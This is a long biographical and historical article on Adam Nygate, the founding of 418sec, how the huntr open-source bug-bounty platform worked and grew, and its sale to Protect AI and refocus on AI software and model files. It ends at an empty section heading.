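# Adam Nygate: from 418sec and huntr to Protect AI

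## Nygate's early career and the founding of 418sec

Adam Nygate is a British software developer and security architect. He co-founded 418sec, a London company that aimed to make open-source software safer, and led its bug-bounty platform, huntr, until the AI security company Protect AI bought the platform in 2023. Through huntr, he paid members of the public to find, and sometimes fix, security flaws in open-source software that volunteers provide for free. After the sale, huntr shifted its focus to open-source tools for building AI systems.

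### Open-source code and its flaws

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Programmers use it because it already does most of what a new program needs, such as reading dates or encrypting passwords. A developer types one command, and a tool called a package manager downloads a package of code from a public store. Packages usually rely on other packages, so one command can bring in hundreds of them, called dependencies, written by people the developer has never heard of. A program's software supply chain is all the outside code and tools behind it, and for an AI system this includes model files that someone else has trained. In 2023 Protect AI, citing the software company Synopsys, reported that nearly 80% of the code in AI and data-analysis projects relied on open-source components, and that more than 40% of those projects contained high-risk flaws. Both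 companies sold tools for finding such flaws.

An open-source project's maintainer, often a volunteer, decides what goes into the project and has to fix it when it breaks. Someone who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, normally tells the maintainer in private, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue gives each known flaw its own number so that users can tell which flaw they are reading about and whether their copy has it. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign the numbers, and huntr later became one. Maintainers don't have to take part. Josh Bressers, who writes about open-source security, told them in October 2026 to care about CVE numbers only if they want to, and added that somebody else will care anyway.

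In *The next step in open-source with*, written for Nominet, the company that runs the .uk internet domain, Rees (2020) quoted Nygate's co-founder Jake Mimoni as saying that the credit-reference company Equifax had lost US$1.4bn to "a single piece of bad code". The code was Apache Struts, an open-source framework for building websites. Its maintainers released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2017-5638, in March 2017, but Equifax had still not installed it when attackers began taking its data about two months later. The example therefore fits 418sec's business better than Mimoni's wording suggests, because Equifax had also lost track of what software it was running.

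Large technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for the flaws they report. They also employ people for triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is new. Volunteer projects seldom have the money for bounties or the people for triage, because nobody buys their software and each company that uses it for free can hope that another will pay for its upkeep. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges security reviews, calls core projects "woefully underfunded" because they lack a profit motive. *Securing open-source infrastructure with OSTIF* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, quotes this with approval. Trail of Bits carries out such reviews, so neither party is neutral. But *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2025)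 starts from a similar premise, that the people who review bug bounty reports have historically lacked a security background and had little or no money for bounties.

When Nygate started, maintainers could not count on large companies to fund help with vulnerability reports. Larger sums have become available since, partly because AI has increased maintainers' workload. In 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced that it was joining Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in giving $12.5 million, through the Linux Foundation, to help projects handle a surge of vulnerability reports written wholly or partly by AI.

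### Developer, then security architect

Nygate began programming at a young age by writing hacks for the zombie mode of the video game Call of Duty, according to the show notes of bug huntr's *It's about the journey not the destination*, an episode of 418sec's own podcast. He told Rees that he had made a web messenger at school to get round a ban, and that half the school was using it within two days, before the teachers shut it down.

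The fullest source for Nygate's jobs is *Adam Nygate*, a profile on The Org, a site that publishes companies' organisation charts. It lists him as a software developer at Gentay Ltd, lead developer at Sageby Pte Ltd (the suffix indicates a company registered in Singapore) and solutions architect at Wisenet. He was also a senior security architect at the Government Digital Service, the unit behind the British government's websites and online services, and cyber security lead at BJSS, a British IT consultancy, where he worked on the firm's range of security services for clients. He has a bachelor's degree in cyber security from Edith Cowan University in Western Australia. The profile doesn't date any of these posts, so their order is a guess from the job titles.

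There is some support for the outline. Zero Hour Podcast's *Adam Nygate*, released in July 2020, introduced him as someone who had lived and worked across Europe and Southeast Asia, which fits the Singapore job. Happenstance's *Adam Nygate*, a 2026 profile that appears to be machine-written, also lists Wisenet, the Government Digital Service and BJSS, but it cites his LinkedIn page and so adds little. Most of this information probably comes from Nygate himself, though the career is ordinary enough that he had little reason to embellish it.

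Nygate's move from development to architecture matters because a security architect has to answer for every package a team uses, including those nobody chose on purpose. Nygate told Rees that on a project for the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, he found problems in the project's open-source code but could not keep up with how fast people were downloading it. He kept wondering why there was no tool that "scans all the code as you pull it in" and lets developers get on with their work.

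Checking packages by hand fails because each one brings its own dependencies, those change with every new version, and a version that had no known flaws on Monday may have a published one by Friday. That makes Nygate's account believable, though it rests on his word. The Government Digital Service was part of the Cabinet Office in those years, so the project may have been part of his job there, or a consultancy such as BJSS could have sent him. Rees placed the episode in "his work as a developer", which doesn't match either job title very well.

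### Two years of caution, then CyLon

Companies House's *Company Overview for 418SEC LTD (11412418)*, the entry in Britain's official register, dates the company to 13 June 2018, though its founders may not have been working on it full time by then. "It took us a long time to go full time on this," Nygate told Rees. He said it took two years because they "had to be sure". Rees did not say when they went full time. If it was around September 2019, when 418sec entered an accelerator, they would have had the idea in late 2017, some months before the company was registered.

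By then there were three founders, longtime friends who were all, according to Rees, in their mid-twenties. Nygate was chief executive. Mimoni, who had an accounting degree and had worked in strategic marketing, became chief marketing officer and left his family's business to do so, which he admitted had hurt. Jamie Slome, the chief technology officer, had been a software engineer and had done research for the European Commission, most recently on driverless cars. The show notes for bug huntr's *huntrs past, present, and future* link to a published paper of his on 5G cars, so his research, at least, is documented outside the founders' own accounts.

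The accelerator was CyLon, a London programme for young security companies. Accelerators coach groups of start-ups for a few months, introduce them to customers and investors, and usually take a small share of each company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Latest Cyber-Defenders Unveiled at 10th CyLon Demo Day* lists 418sec among nine companies that joined in September 2019. They had three months of workshops and mentoring, then pitched to more than 150 prospective customers, investors and partners. Nygate told Rees that the founders had also needed "the validation of getting accepted". Companies House records show that Mimoni and Slome became directors on 14 October 2019, a few weeks into the programme. Joining CyLon seems to have prompted the founders to formalise their partnership.

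It is less clear how much money came with the place. Nominet (2018) reported that each company in CyLon's seventh London group received £15,000. For the eighth, in September 2018, Information Security Buzz reported the same amount in return for 3% of the shares, which values a company at £500,000. 418sec was in the tenth group, and *CyLon Hits a Cyber Startup Century*, the announcement of that group in The Fintech Times, gives no sum. If the terms had not changed, CyLon's pre-seed money would have paid one developer for a few months. The founders also had free AWS credits, and later wrote that these freed up their "limited capital".

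Rees's article is the fullest account of these years, but it comes from an interested party. Nominet had agreed to support CyLon with money and services until the end of 2020, so Rees was writing on a sponsor's website about a company that the sponsorship had helped. She wrote of the founders, "Their combined intelligence and technical skill are as fierce as their passion," and said their partners and clients included "some well known names", without naming any. The article is good evidence of how the founders described themselves in January 2020, but poor evidence of how the business was doing.

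### The screening tool and trustd

Descriptions of 418sec's product from this period differ. When the CyLon group began, The Fintech Times wrote that the company monitored open-source dependencies so that vulnerabilities would be reported and "eventually patched". At the demo day three months later, Infosecurity Magazine wrote that 418sec helped developers use open-source code in a safe and compliant way. In January 2020, Rees described a tool that kept problematic code from entering an organisation at all.

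A monitor watches code that a company already uses and alerts the company when someone publishes a flaw in it. A gate sits between the public store and the developer. When the package manager asks for a package, the gate typically checks that version against lists of known flaws, and perhaps against the company's rules on licences, then allows or blocks it. One tool can do both jobs, and Rees did not explain how 418sec's version worked, but a gate is closer to what Nygate had wanted at the Cabinet Office.

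A year before 418sec arrived, CyLon had already taken in a similar company, Meterian, whose platform, as Information Security Buzz described it, scanned software projects for risks in their open-source code before release. 418sec meant to check the download instead of the project, but a customer might not have cared much about the difference. The demand lasted. In July 2026, UKTN's *Cyber startup Ossprey raises £2m to tackle AI supply chain threats* (2026) reported an investment in Ossprey, another London company that inspects open-source dependencies before they reach live systems. Ossprey looks for code that somebody has planted on purpose, whereas flaws like the one in the Equifax case are accidental.

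The founders soon became critical of scanning. In *How a startup wants to help secure the open source ecosystem*, a guest post for AWS written after huntr's launch in early 2020, Nygate, Mimoni and Slome complained that scanners look for known vulnerabilities but "don't always provide solutions". The same is true of a gate, which can block a flawed package but leaves the flaw in place and the developer still needing something that does the package's job. Someone has to write the fix, and huntr at first paid people to do that.

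The same post ends with a note on the founders that mentions a second product, trustd, "the first managed and assured open source supply chain for enterprises". This was probably the CyLon tool under a new name, or something that grew out of it, since the customers are the same and trust in outside code was already the selling point at the demo day. But nobody at 418sec appears to have said so in public. The post also mentions an unnamed tool that helps organisations scan their existing code, which could be trustd, a part of it or something else. Rees's article might have settled the matter, but her sentence about the product breaks off at a comma, where the name would have been.

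### Who founded 418sec

Accounts of the founding differ. Nygate, Mimoni and Slome signed the earlier AWS post as co-founders of 418sec. In its August 2023 press release, Protect AI credited huntr.dev to "418Sec Founder, Adam Nygate" and did not mention the other two.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Protect AI was describing who started the platform, and calling someone a company's founder does not rule out other founders. Zero Hour Podcast had already introduced Nygate as "Founder of 418Sec" in July 2020, before the sale and while Mimoni and Slome were both still directors, and 418sec's podcast notes call him "the brain behind the idea" of huntr. Companies House records show that Mimoni left the board in November 2020 and Slome in September 2022, so Nygate was the only one of the three left to quote at the time of the sale. The release is also unreliable on exact wording,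 since it wrongly expands CNA as "Certified Naming Authority".

The register complicates both versions. The first directors, in June 2018, were Adam Nygate and a Daniel William Nygate, who resigned on 26 May 2019, before CyLon and before Mimoni or Slome joined the board. Menna's *418SEC LTD*, a commercial copy of the registry data, lists only the two Nygates as persons with significant control, both from the first day. That status generally means holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes. If the copy is complete, neither Mimoni nor Slome ever held that much, and the three friends were not equal owners.

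Most likely, Adam Nygate had the idea and set up the company, and Mimoni and Slome were co-founders of the business that went to market in 2019. Adam is therefore best described as a co-founder of 418sec. Daniel Nygate's role is less clear. Neither Rees nor the three founders in their AWS post mentioned him, and the register does not show what he did for the company or whether he and Adam are related.

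## How huntr worked and grew, 2020 to 2023

418sec launched huntr in early 2020, soon after leaving the CyLon accelerator. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Public Roadmap*, the company opened the platform's public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, on 25 March. Within about a year, it had rebuilt huntr at least twice and was paying mainly for a different kind of work.

In their guest post for AWS, Nygate and colleagues accepted the common belief that "many eyes" make open-source code safer, because somebody should notice a flaw before an attacker uses it. But the founders argued that reviewers concentrate on a small share of the code and on projects with direct corporate sponsors, which leaves most of the rest less secure. Hardly anyone has a reason to read a small package that parses dates, for example.

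The founders thought that the three usual remedies fell short. On feature-request platforms, companies pay developers to add new features to a project, which doesn't fix its existing flaws, though the founders only implied this. Scanners often come without a fix. Sponsors who pay a project every month aren't promised any particular work, so when a flaw turns up they can only hope that someone deals with it.

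huntr would pay for one finished security fix at a time. The payer could see what the money had bought, and a developer with no connection to a project had a reason to open its code. It was a sensible idea, though narrower than the argument behind it. huntr started with flaws that somebody had already found, whereas the trouble with too few eyes is mostly that nobody has looked. A one-off payment also gave the project nobody to look after the code the following year, which a monthly sponsorship at least might.

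### Twenty-five dollars a fix

In the first version of huntr, an organisation told 418sec which open-source packages it depended on, and 418sec turned the vulnerabilities in those packages into bounties on its website. A developer picked one, downloaded the code and wrote a fix. 418sec paid the developer $25 after approving the fix. The founders wrote that they were still experimenting with the price.

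$25 is very little for security work. It makes more sense for small packages, where a fix can be a few lines that check an input before the program uses it, and where the developer may want the practice as much as the money. 418sec also offered recognition by praising developers on social media and choosing a top "huntr" every month. The best could become "sheriffs", whom it would pay to review other people's fixes. A company with three founders could not have checked many fixes itself.

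The company's podcast was part of the same effort. Its first episode, bug huntr's *How a 16 year old made top 100 on HackerOne*, was an interview with Michele Romano, an Italian teenager who was April's huntr of the month. Romano already ranked 98th in the world on HackerOne, a much larger bug-bounty platform. Nygate was the guest on the seventh episode, where, according to bug huntr, listeners could learn what was coming next on huntr.

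The founders wrote on AWS's blog that they built the first version in two weeks, using ready-made AWS services for storage, databases and running code. They had good reason to credit AWS there, but two weeks is believable for a website that listed bounties and left the difficult work of judging fixes to people.

They also wrote that "more than 60% of issues" had been fixed since the launch, but gave no underlying count, so the total could have been 20 issues or 2,000. 418sec approved the fixes itself, but users of a package stayed exposed until the maintainer put the fix into the official version, and it isn't clear which of these steps counted as "fixed". The founders mentioned separately that the wider community was adopting fixes, which suggests that some of the fixes in the 60% had not yet been adopted.

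They did not say who funded the $25. They wanted more organisations to sponsor huntr, but also wrote that AWS's free credits had released some of their capital "to give back to the community", so 418sec probably funded at least some of the bounties itself.

### From a public database to private reports

By about the end of 2020, anyone could add a flaw to huntr without waiting for a company to name the package. In instructions posted on GitHub, which use 1 December 2020 as an example date, huntr asked the finder to write two files. One held details such as the affected versions and a severity score. The other described the flaw and, in the suggested template, included a working demonstration of an attack. The finder submitted both files to an open database, where software checked them for minimum quality and published them on huntr's website if they passed.

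Developers then wrote their fixes in 418sec's own copy of the project, which the company said it did to avoid bothering "the true maintainer" with long discussions. But this meant strangers could read how to attack a package before its maintainer had fixed it. The maintainer might not even have heard of the flaw, because none of the steps required the finder to get in touch. This reversed the usual practice of telling the maintainer first and the public later.

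418sec changed how huntr worked in the spring of 2021. That April, The Daily Swig's *New web targets for the discerning hacker* (2021), a monthly round-up on the security news site, described huntr as a new platform with rewards for flaws in "any of the 28 million public repositories on GitHub". huntr was about a year old by then, so 418sec had probably relaunched it. Reports now stayed private until the maintainer had dealt with them. That same month, CVE Program's *New CNA* (2021) announced that huntr could assign CVE numbers to flaws that researchers reported to it in other people's code. It was one of 166 organisations that could do so.

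418sec doesn't appear to have explained the change at any length. The closest it came to giving a reason was in its description of huntr on SourceForge, a software directory, which says the company believed in supporting "all of open source and not just enterprise-backed projects". This echoes the founders' complaint about which projects get scrutiny. The first version of huntr had helped only a little with that because companies chose the packages, although their dependencies do include plenty of obscure ones. There was probably a business reason too. The supply of known flaws was limited, but the public could keep finding new ones, and huntr, as a CNA, could assign CVE numbers to them itself. The SourceForge description also lists CVEs as a reward, alongside bounties and "swag", since being credited on a CVE helps researchers get work.

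huntr's *Terms of Service* set out who got paid for what. The terms in force in April 2024 date from after the sale, but huntr told users when it moved to its new web address in 2023 that the submission process remained the same at its core. They are therefore a fair guide to the two years before, though perhaps not in every detail.

In early 2020 huntr paid developers only for fixing flaws, but it later typically paid more for reporting them. A researcher filled in a form, and huntr passed the report to the project's maintainer, even if the maintainer had never signed up. If the maintainer confirmed the flaw, huntr had up to two months to pay the researcher a bounty. Whoever then wrote a fix that the maintainer accepted could earn a bonus, usually 25% of the bounty for the report. Maintainers could earn this bonus themselves, but huntr didn't pay them for reporting flaws in their own projects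 or for reviewing other people's reports.

One weakness was the reliance on maintainers. huntr's terms committed them to checking reports promptly, but a maintainer who had never registered had not agreed to those terms, and the researcher's money depended on that maintainer's unpaid work. If the researcher and maintainer disagreed, huntr offered only informal mediation. Researchers also had to give huntr exclusive rights to their reports and fixes, which huntr could then pass on to the project. They could not contact the maintainer about a flaw through any other channel unless huntr agreed.

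Huntr funded the bounties partly with its own money and partly with money from clients, which could be open-source projects, their sponsors or companies that used the software. For some projects without a client, huntr paid the whole bounty. Ecosyste.ms' *huntr* records that it also had a fund on Open Collective, where projects can raise and spend money in public. 418sec did not state in its terms how much each source contributed, so it is unclear from them whether customers paid for most of the bounties or huntr was mainly spending its investors' money to attract researchers.

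### A report about node-fetch

node-fetch is a package that JavaScript programs use to request data from websites. Suppose a program used it to contact site A with a user's login cookie, and site A redirected the request to site B. node-fetch followed the redirect and gave site B the same cookie and login details, according to the description in Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-13054* (2022). Whoever ran site B could then try to use them to get into the user's account on site A.

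A researcher with the username ranjit-git found the flaw in node-fetch. Someone at huntr, apparently Jamie Slome, then opened a public GitHub thread, *Potential security issue*, which told the project that a researcher had found a problem and asked for a private contact address, without describing the flaw. After the maintainer replied with an email address, huntr posted a link to the report that only people with permission to change the project's code could open. Huntr asked the maintainer to mark the report valid or invalid so that the researcher would get the reward, and added that the maintainer could "bag a bounty" for fixing the flaw.

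Someone, probably the researcher, then pointed out that a fix already existed and asked the maintainer to mark the report as valid. The maintainer did so and linked to the fix, which he hoped to release soon. Nobody in the thread mentioned a sum, so the size of the bounty is unknown. It is also unknown whether the maintainer claimed the bonus.

huntr assigned the number CVE-2022-0235, and the entry became public on 16 January 2022, as OSV's *CVE-2022-0235* (2022) records. Users could protect themselves by updating to version 2.6.7 or 3.1.1, according to Mend's *CVE-2022-0235* (2022). The process had worked more or less as huntr intended. A stranger found a real flaw in a widely used package and the maintainer fixed it.

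huntr and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated the flaw's severity differently. huntr scored it at 8.8 out of 10, or high, in the CVE Program's *CVE-2022-0235*, while NVD's analysts scored it at 6.1, or medium, in NVD's *CVE-2022-0235*. Both used CVSS, a standard formula that combines how easy an attack is with how much damage it does, but they chose different inputs. Their scores for ease were still equal. huntr assumed that the attacker needed an account but no help from the victim, NVD's analysts assumed that the attacker needed the victim's help but no account, and the formula lowers the score by the same amount for either requirement.

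The gap comes from the damage ratings. huntr gave the highest rating to all three kinds of damage in the formula: leaked data, altered data and loss of service. NVD rated the first two low and the third none. NVD seems right about the third, because a stolen cookie doesn't normally take a website offline. But its low rating for leaked data looks rather mild if the cookie gives access to somebody's account. huntr's 8.8 is probably too high, but I would not treat NVD's 6.1 as the true value either.

 

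The fix also took time to spread, and some systems never received it. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, chose not to patch two older Ubuntu releases because their standard support had ended (Canonical, *CVE-2022-0235*, 2022). The CVE entry also links to a security notice from the industrial manufacturer Siemens, so some Siemens products presumably included the package.

### What users complained about

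Other maintainers had more trouble accessing huntr's reports. The GitHub thread *Trying to get in touch regarding a security issue* begins with almost the same form letter, but a maintainer objected that all of huntr's reports were private. Slome replied that the maintainer could log in with a GitHub account, or that huntr could make the reports public. The offer to publish is odd, since nobody in the thread had yet mentioned a fix for any of the four flaws. The maintainer tried to log in and still couldn't see the reports. The project eventually fixed three of the flaws.

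418sec also kept a public list of bugs and requests, which Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / 418sec/huntr issues and pull requests* preserves. Many are routine, and dozens are near-identical submissions from huntr's own helper account. The rest give a reasonable idea of what annoyed people, although those who file requests are usually the keenest users.

Researchers complained most about scoring. On 19 May 2022, according to GitHub's *Issues*, a user asked for a way to challenge a maintainer's severity rating, and another later wanted maintainers to justify any downgrade. Others objected to losing reputation when their reports duplicated earlier ones. One of them singled out private duplicates, which is a fair complaint because researchers can't check for reports that huntr keeps secret. An older request, in the part of the list that Ecosyste.ms holds, was for a way to flag projects as "hostile, unresponsive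 or uncooperative".

Maintainers wanted more control over publication and less email. One asked for a way to delay a report's publication, and another wanted huntr to treat fixing a flaw and publishing it as separate steps. Somebody noticed that maintainers could publish a report before they had fixed the flaw. A user asked huntr not to misrepresent who had written a comment.

Slome wrote up many of the requests himself, which suggests that he was passing on what users had told him. In July 2022, for example, he proposed combining several notices of new reports into one email. 418sec closed the requests about delaying publication and about separating publication from the fix. It also closed a request to let maintainers report flaws in their own projects. The later terms allow this, so 418sec evidently acted on some of the requests. It marked a complaint about a waiting period "wontdo". The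 requests about severity ratings, private duplicates and the combined email were still open about two years later.

The request to flag unresponsive projects also stayed open, and it concerned the weak point in the payment system. In its 2023 notes on the move, huntr said its first goal was a review process that could publish reports when a maintainer was unresponsive or uncooperative. By then, huntr had new owners with their own security staff.

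### Counting the growth

In an August 2023 press release, Protect AI said huntr had 10,000 researchers and was the fifth-largest CNA of 2022. The release misstated what CNA stands for, so its other details need checking. Outsiders can't verify the number of researchers. Anyone with a GitHub account could sign up, so 10,000 accounts might include only a few hundred people who ever submitted a valid report.

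CVE numbers are easier to check, because every entry names the CNA that assigned it. RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the @huntrdev CNA?* counts 1,582 entries from huntr.dev since 2021, which puts it 30th of 370 CNAs. That doesn't refute the claim about 2022, because an all-time ranking favours organisations that have assigned numbers for decades, and huntr.dev has published nothing in the last two years of the count.

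RadicalNotion.AI doesn't split the total by year, but NVD's audits of huntr's entries give a rough idea of the pace. NVD had audited one entry by 25 June 2021 (NVD, *CWE Statistics for huntr.dev as of 06/25/2021*, 2021) and 11 by 27 August (NVD, *CWE Statistics for huntr.dev as of 08/27/2021*, 2021). It agreed with huntr about the type of flaw in nine of the 11. NVD's *Audit History for huntr.dev* lists 38 audit dates for 2021, about 140 for 2022 and about 100 for 2023. This makes 2022 very likely huntr's busiest year, though these are not CVE counts, because a single audit can cover any number of entries.

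If half of the 1,582 entries date from 2022, huntr assigned around 800 that year. The claim that this placed it fifth among CNAs is plausible, and sorting the public CVE files by year and CNA would settle it.

The number of projects that received reports matters more for the founders' original argument. For a later survey of maintainers about huntr, Ayala and colleagues drew their first sample from 558 GitHub projects with validated reports between July 2021 and December 2023. That is about 0.002% of the 28 million repositories that huntr had opened to researchers, though most of those are probably abandoned or private experiments that nobody else uses. Several hundred projects is a respectable number for a small company, and few of them would otherwise have had money for a bounty.

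Even so, the project that appears most often in huntr's CVEs is Vim, a well-known text editor that programmers have used since the 1990s. Two of the most common types of flaw in huntr's entries are memory errors, which researchers can find in bulk by feeding a program random input until it crashes. Vim was probably a productive place to look because it is written in C, a language prone to such errors. Huntr's bounty was open to every project, but researchers could still concentrate on those where valid reports were easiest to find.

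These figures can't show whether the software became safer. The number of CVEs rises when more people search, whatever the state of the code. About half of huntr's entries are rated high or critical, but that means less if other scores were as generous as the one for node-fetch. A proper test would compare the remaining flaws or later attacks in similar projects with and without bounties, but nobody appears to have done this for huntr. RadicalNotion.AI reports that none of huntr's CVEs is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That may be because the fixes came in time or because attackers were never interested in those flaws.

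## The sale to Protect AI and what followed

On 8 August 2023 Protect AI, a Seattle company that sells security tools to businesses building AI systems, announced that it had bought huntr. Neither side gave a price. Novinson (2023) wrote for Information Security Media Group that Protect AI had raised $35 million less than two weeks earlier. Some of that money may have paid for huntr, since Protect AI had said it would spend part of it on research into threats unique to AI. Protect AI seems to have bought all of 418SEC LTD, the company behind huntr, because huntr's terms of service from after the sale describe 418SEC as "a part of Protect AI, Inc."

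Ian Swanson, Protect AI's chief executive, told Novinson, "We tested Huntr at the end of 2022." He said the researchers had found flaws deep in AI packages, and that a crowd of them would make Protect AI a leader in threat research sooner than it could become one alone. This is a plausible reason for buying the company, although Protect AI doesn't appear to have published the test results. Swanson also said researchers found thousands of flaws on huntr every year, which seems too high because huntr.dev assigned only 1,582 CVE numbers in its whole existence. Some valid reports never get a number, but that may not account for such a large difference.

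In Protect AI's press release, Nygate said that huntr's mission "now exclusively centers" on AI flaws and that he was "thrilled to expand our reward system". He did not explain why huntr should drop everything else. In its notes for users, huntr said that efforts to secure the software supply chain had overlooked AI and that a narrower scope would leave more money for each bounty. It also admitted that this was "a change from the original vision". huntr would now concentrate on a few projects, although its founders had started it because a few projects got most of the scrutiny.

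A company's announcements are good evidence of the date of a sale, the new rules and the company's stated reasons. They are much weaker evidence of whether the plan worked or which parts of it were Nygate's idea, especially as publicists often draft the quotations.

### From 28 million repositories to 125

Before the sale, researchers could report flaws in any public project on GitHub. Afterwards, they could choose from a list of repositories for the packages, frameworks and large general-purpose models that developers use to build AI systems. The list started with just over 125 repositories, according to Novinson. Ordinary software flaws still counted if they affected such systems, but huntr gave priority to flaws that let an attacker read or change a model or its training data, and said it might pay up to ten times the usual bounty for them.

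The highest bounty was $50,000, 2,000 times what huntr had paid for a fix in 2020. The first contest, which also had a $50,000 reward, was on Hugging Face Transformers, an open-source library for downloading and running trained models. Protect AI did not say whether one person could win the whole reward.

Typical payments were far lower. According to Protect AI's later product page, *Detect, assess, and remediate vulnerabilities in your AI supply chain*, more than 15,000 researchers and maintainers had earned over $500,000 between them, an average of about $33 each. Ten bounties at the maximum would total $500,000, so presumably most members earned nothing and a few did well.

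Huntr stopped taking new reports for bounties on projects outside AI. It told those projects' maintainers to save their data elsewhere and promised to keep their access unchanged only until 30 November 2023. Vim, the text editor with more huntr CVEs than any other project, was presumably among those it dropped. Researchers who had already sent in reports would still get their bounties, but only if someone validated the reports by the same date. That was hard on researchers waiting for a volunteer maintainer, since a good report could miss the deadline.

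The projects that stayed on the list got more help. Protect AI's own security staff would take part in triage, and maintainers could have huntr automatically reject reports about certain files or types of flaw. In its *Participation Guidelines* from this period, huntr recognises a duty not to overwhelm maintainers with poor reports, but reserves the right to overrule a maintainer who doesn't want a CVE for a flaw. Huntr had long needed a way to proceed when maintainers never replied, but this rule also covered maintainers who had replied and refused.

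Some outside evidence suggests that the new focus produced results. Protect AI's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Platforms* (2024) quotes the trade publication SecurityWeek, which reported that huntr's members had found several severe flaws within about a month. The flaws were in Hugging Face's software and in MLflow and ClearML, two tools for managing machine-learning projects. By May 2024, Protect AI put the rate at more than 50 flaws a month.

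Swanson had expected most of huntr's 10,000 researchers to stay. The company's count rose to 15,000 by May 2024 and to more than 19,000 by November 2025, but a running total could have risen even if many of the original researchers had left.

### Early notice for paying customers

Protect AI planned to sell what huntr's researchers found. Novinson reported that its customers would learn of flaws in AI software weeks before the public did. Radar, which lists the AI components a company relies on, was to be the first product to use these findings. Swanson said Radar would take in huntr's feed by late September 2023, so customers could see which flaws affected them and how to fix them.

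Protect AI launched a second product, Sightline, on 6 May 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Sightline from Protect AI provides insights into artificial intelligence vulnerabilities* (2024). Sightline is a database of flaws in AI software, and its original material came mainly from huntr's reports. Public entries were free to read. Paying customers could also read entries that were not yet public, and had unlimited use of automated scanners that check a company's own systems for a given flaw.

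The obvious objection is that every customer who hears early about an unfixed flaw could leak the details, and a leak would mostly harm users who haven't paid. The arrangement also gives the seller a reason to keep flaws secret for longer, because the delay is part of what it sells. A volunteer maintainer who fixed the flaw for nothing might reasonably resent that.

Protect AI doesn't appear to have answered this objection directly. The closest it comes is on its product pages, which offer early access to "fixed" vulnerabilities. If that word is accurate, customers did not hear about flaws that had no fix, and the worst version of the objection fails. But the announcement of Sightline promised enterprise customers "undisclosed findings" without saying they were fixed, and Protect AI did not define "fixed". A maintainer can write a fix weeks before releasing a version that contains it, and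 until then most users can't install it.

The company's figures give some support to the claim. The product page lists 165 flaws from the previous 90 days, 56 flaws not yet public and an average head start of 31 days. At that rate, holding back every flaw for 31 days would leave about 57 unpublished at any one time, close to the 56 listed. So customers probably heard about nearly every flaw about a month before the public. A month is a common wait between a fix and publication, but a short one between a researcher's report and publication, because volunteers often need longer than that to write a fix. The match is looser in another version of the page, Protect AI's *The First AI/ML Supply Chain Vulnerability Database*, which lists 171 flaws, 56 unpublished and 35 days.

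Other organisations also wait before publishing. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding serious flaws, gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and publishes the details 30 days after the fix becomes available, so that users have time to update. Some open-source projects also give selected organisations advance notice, on strict conditions. CNCF TAG Security's *Embargo Policy*, from a security group for cloud-computing projects, forbids recipients from sharing or even hinting at the information before the agreed date, and removes anyone who breaks the rule.

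Sightline's delay was therefore ordinary, but Protect AI sold access during it. Its customer contracts may have required secrecy, though it published no comparable policy. It also did not say what it would tell customers about flaws whose maintainers never responded, and huntr had said in 2023 that it wanted to publish those. The objection is still strongest for these flaws because they might have no fix.

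### Nygate at Protect AI

The Org lists Nygate as Head of Product, Threat Research, at Protect AI from July 2023, the month before the announcement. Chloé Messdaghi was Head of Threat Research. Protect AI doesn't seem to have published a description of either job. Usually a head of threat research leads the people who look for flaws, and a head of product decides what the company builds from their work. If Protect AI divided the work this way, Nygate was responsible for huntr's website and perhaps Sightline, but this is only a guess from the titles.

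Messdaghi was more visible than Nygate at first. In the press release, which did not mention Nygate's new job, she promised researchers "transparency and fair compensation". Three days later she was due to chair a panel on AI bug bounties at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas.

Other colleagues later spoke for huntr on the MLSecOps Podcast, which belonged to Protect AI's community for machine-learning security. One episode featured "leaders from the huntr community": threat researcher Dan McInerney, engineer Marcello Salvati and community manager Madison Vorbrich. Nygate doesn't appear to have been a guest on the podcast, or to have published articles of his own at Protect AI.

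The main evidence of Nygate's views is a short talk he gave, probably in May 2024, at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event. Protect AI wrote a summary of the talk, *Navigating Vulnerabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, and ended it with a pitch for its products, so the summary probably follows Nygate's outline but may not use his wording.

In the talk, Nygate divided the AI supply chain into datasets, models and software. A company may use its own data, such as a hospital's patient records, or get data from a public collection or the system's users. It may train a model itself or download one from a site such as Hugging Face and adapt it. The software includes the open-source tools that connect the data and models and deploy the finished system. Checking only the software, as most supply-chain tools did, therefore misses problems in the datasets and models.

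He gave several reasons for treating AI differently. If somebody tampers with a model, the change is nearly impossible to find or undo, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its contents as a programmer reads code. A single model file can hold much of a company's intellectual property. AI systems often have access to sensitive information. Developers have also written many of the open-source tools quickly, without the security that large companies expect.

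The point about tampering is the strongest, because the usual method of reading and repairing code can't handle it. The point about hurried tools is true of much open-source software, and Nygate had been paying people to fix such problems since 2020. Much of huntr's work after the sale was of the same kind. When Protect AI launched Sightline, its examples of notable finds were flaws in AI software that let an outsider run code on someone else's machine, a problem long familiar from other software. The summary's claim that the AI supply chain is "a whole new beast" fits the datasets and models better than the software.

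### Model files

Huntr later added a programme that pays researchers who show that a model file format, or a tool for reading it, is unsafe. Developers save trained models in files that other people can download and load into their own programs. These files come in dozens of formats. Some can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the programs that open them can have flaws, so loading a stranger's model carries some of the risk of running a stranger's software.

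The findings are useful to anyone who sells a scanner for model files. Protect AI had one called Guardian, and Palo Alto Networks, which later bought Protect AI, has another. Palo Alto Networks (2025) says its scanner covers more than 35 formats and draws on huntr's community as well as its own researchers. Huntr's bounties are now more closely tied to a product than they were in 2020, when the founders wanted sponsors to pay for fixes that everybody could use.

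Nygate's part in the programme is undocumented. He may well have helped to plan it, since it falls within the area his job title describes, but McInerney and Salvati were the guests when The MLSecOps Podcast's *AI Security* covered huntr's move into model files. They also discussed Vulnhuntr, which uses large language models to find flaws in code without human help, as do other tools that would soon cause trouble for bug bounties.

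### Palo Alto Networks and the contests

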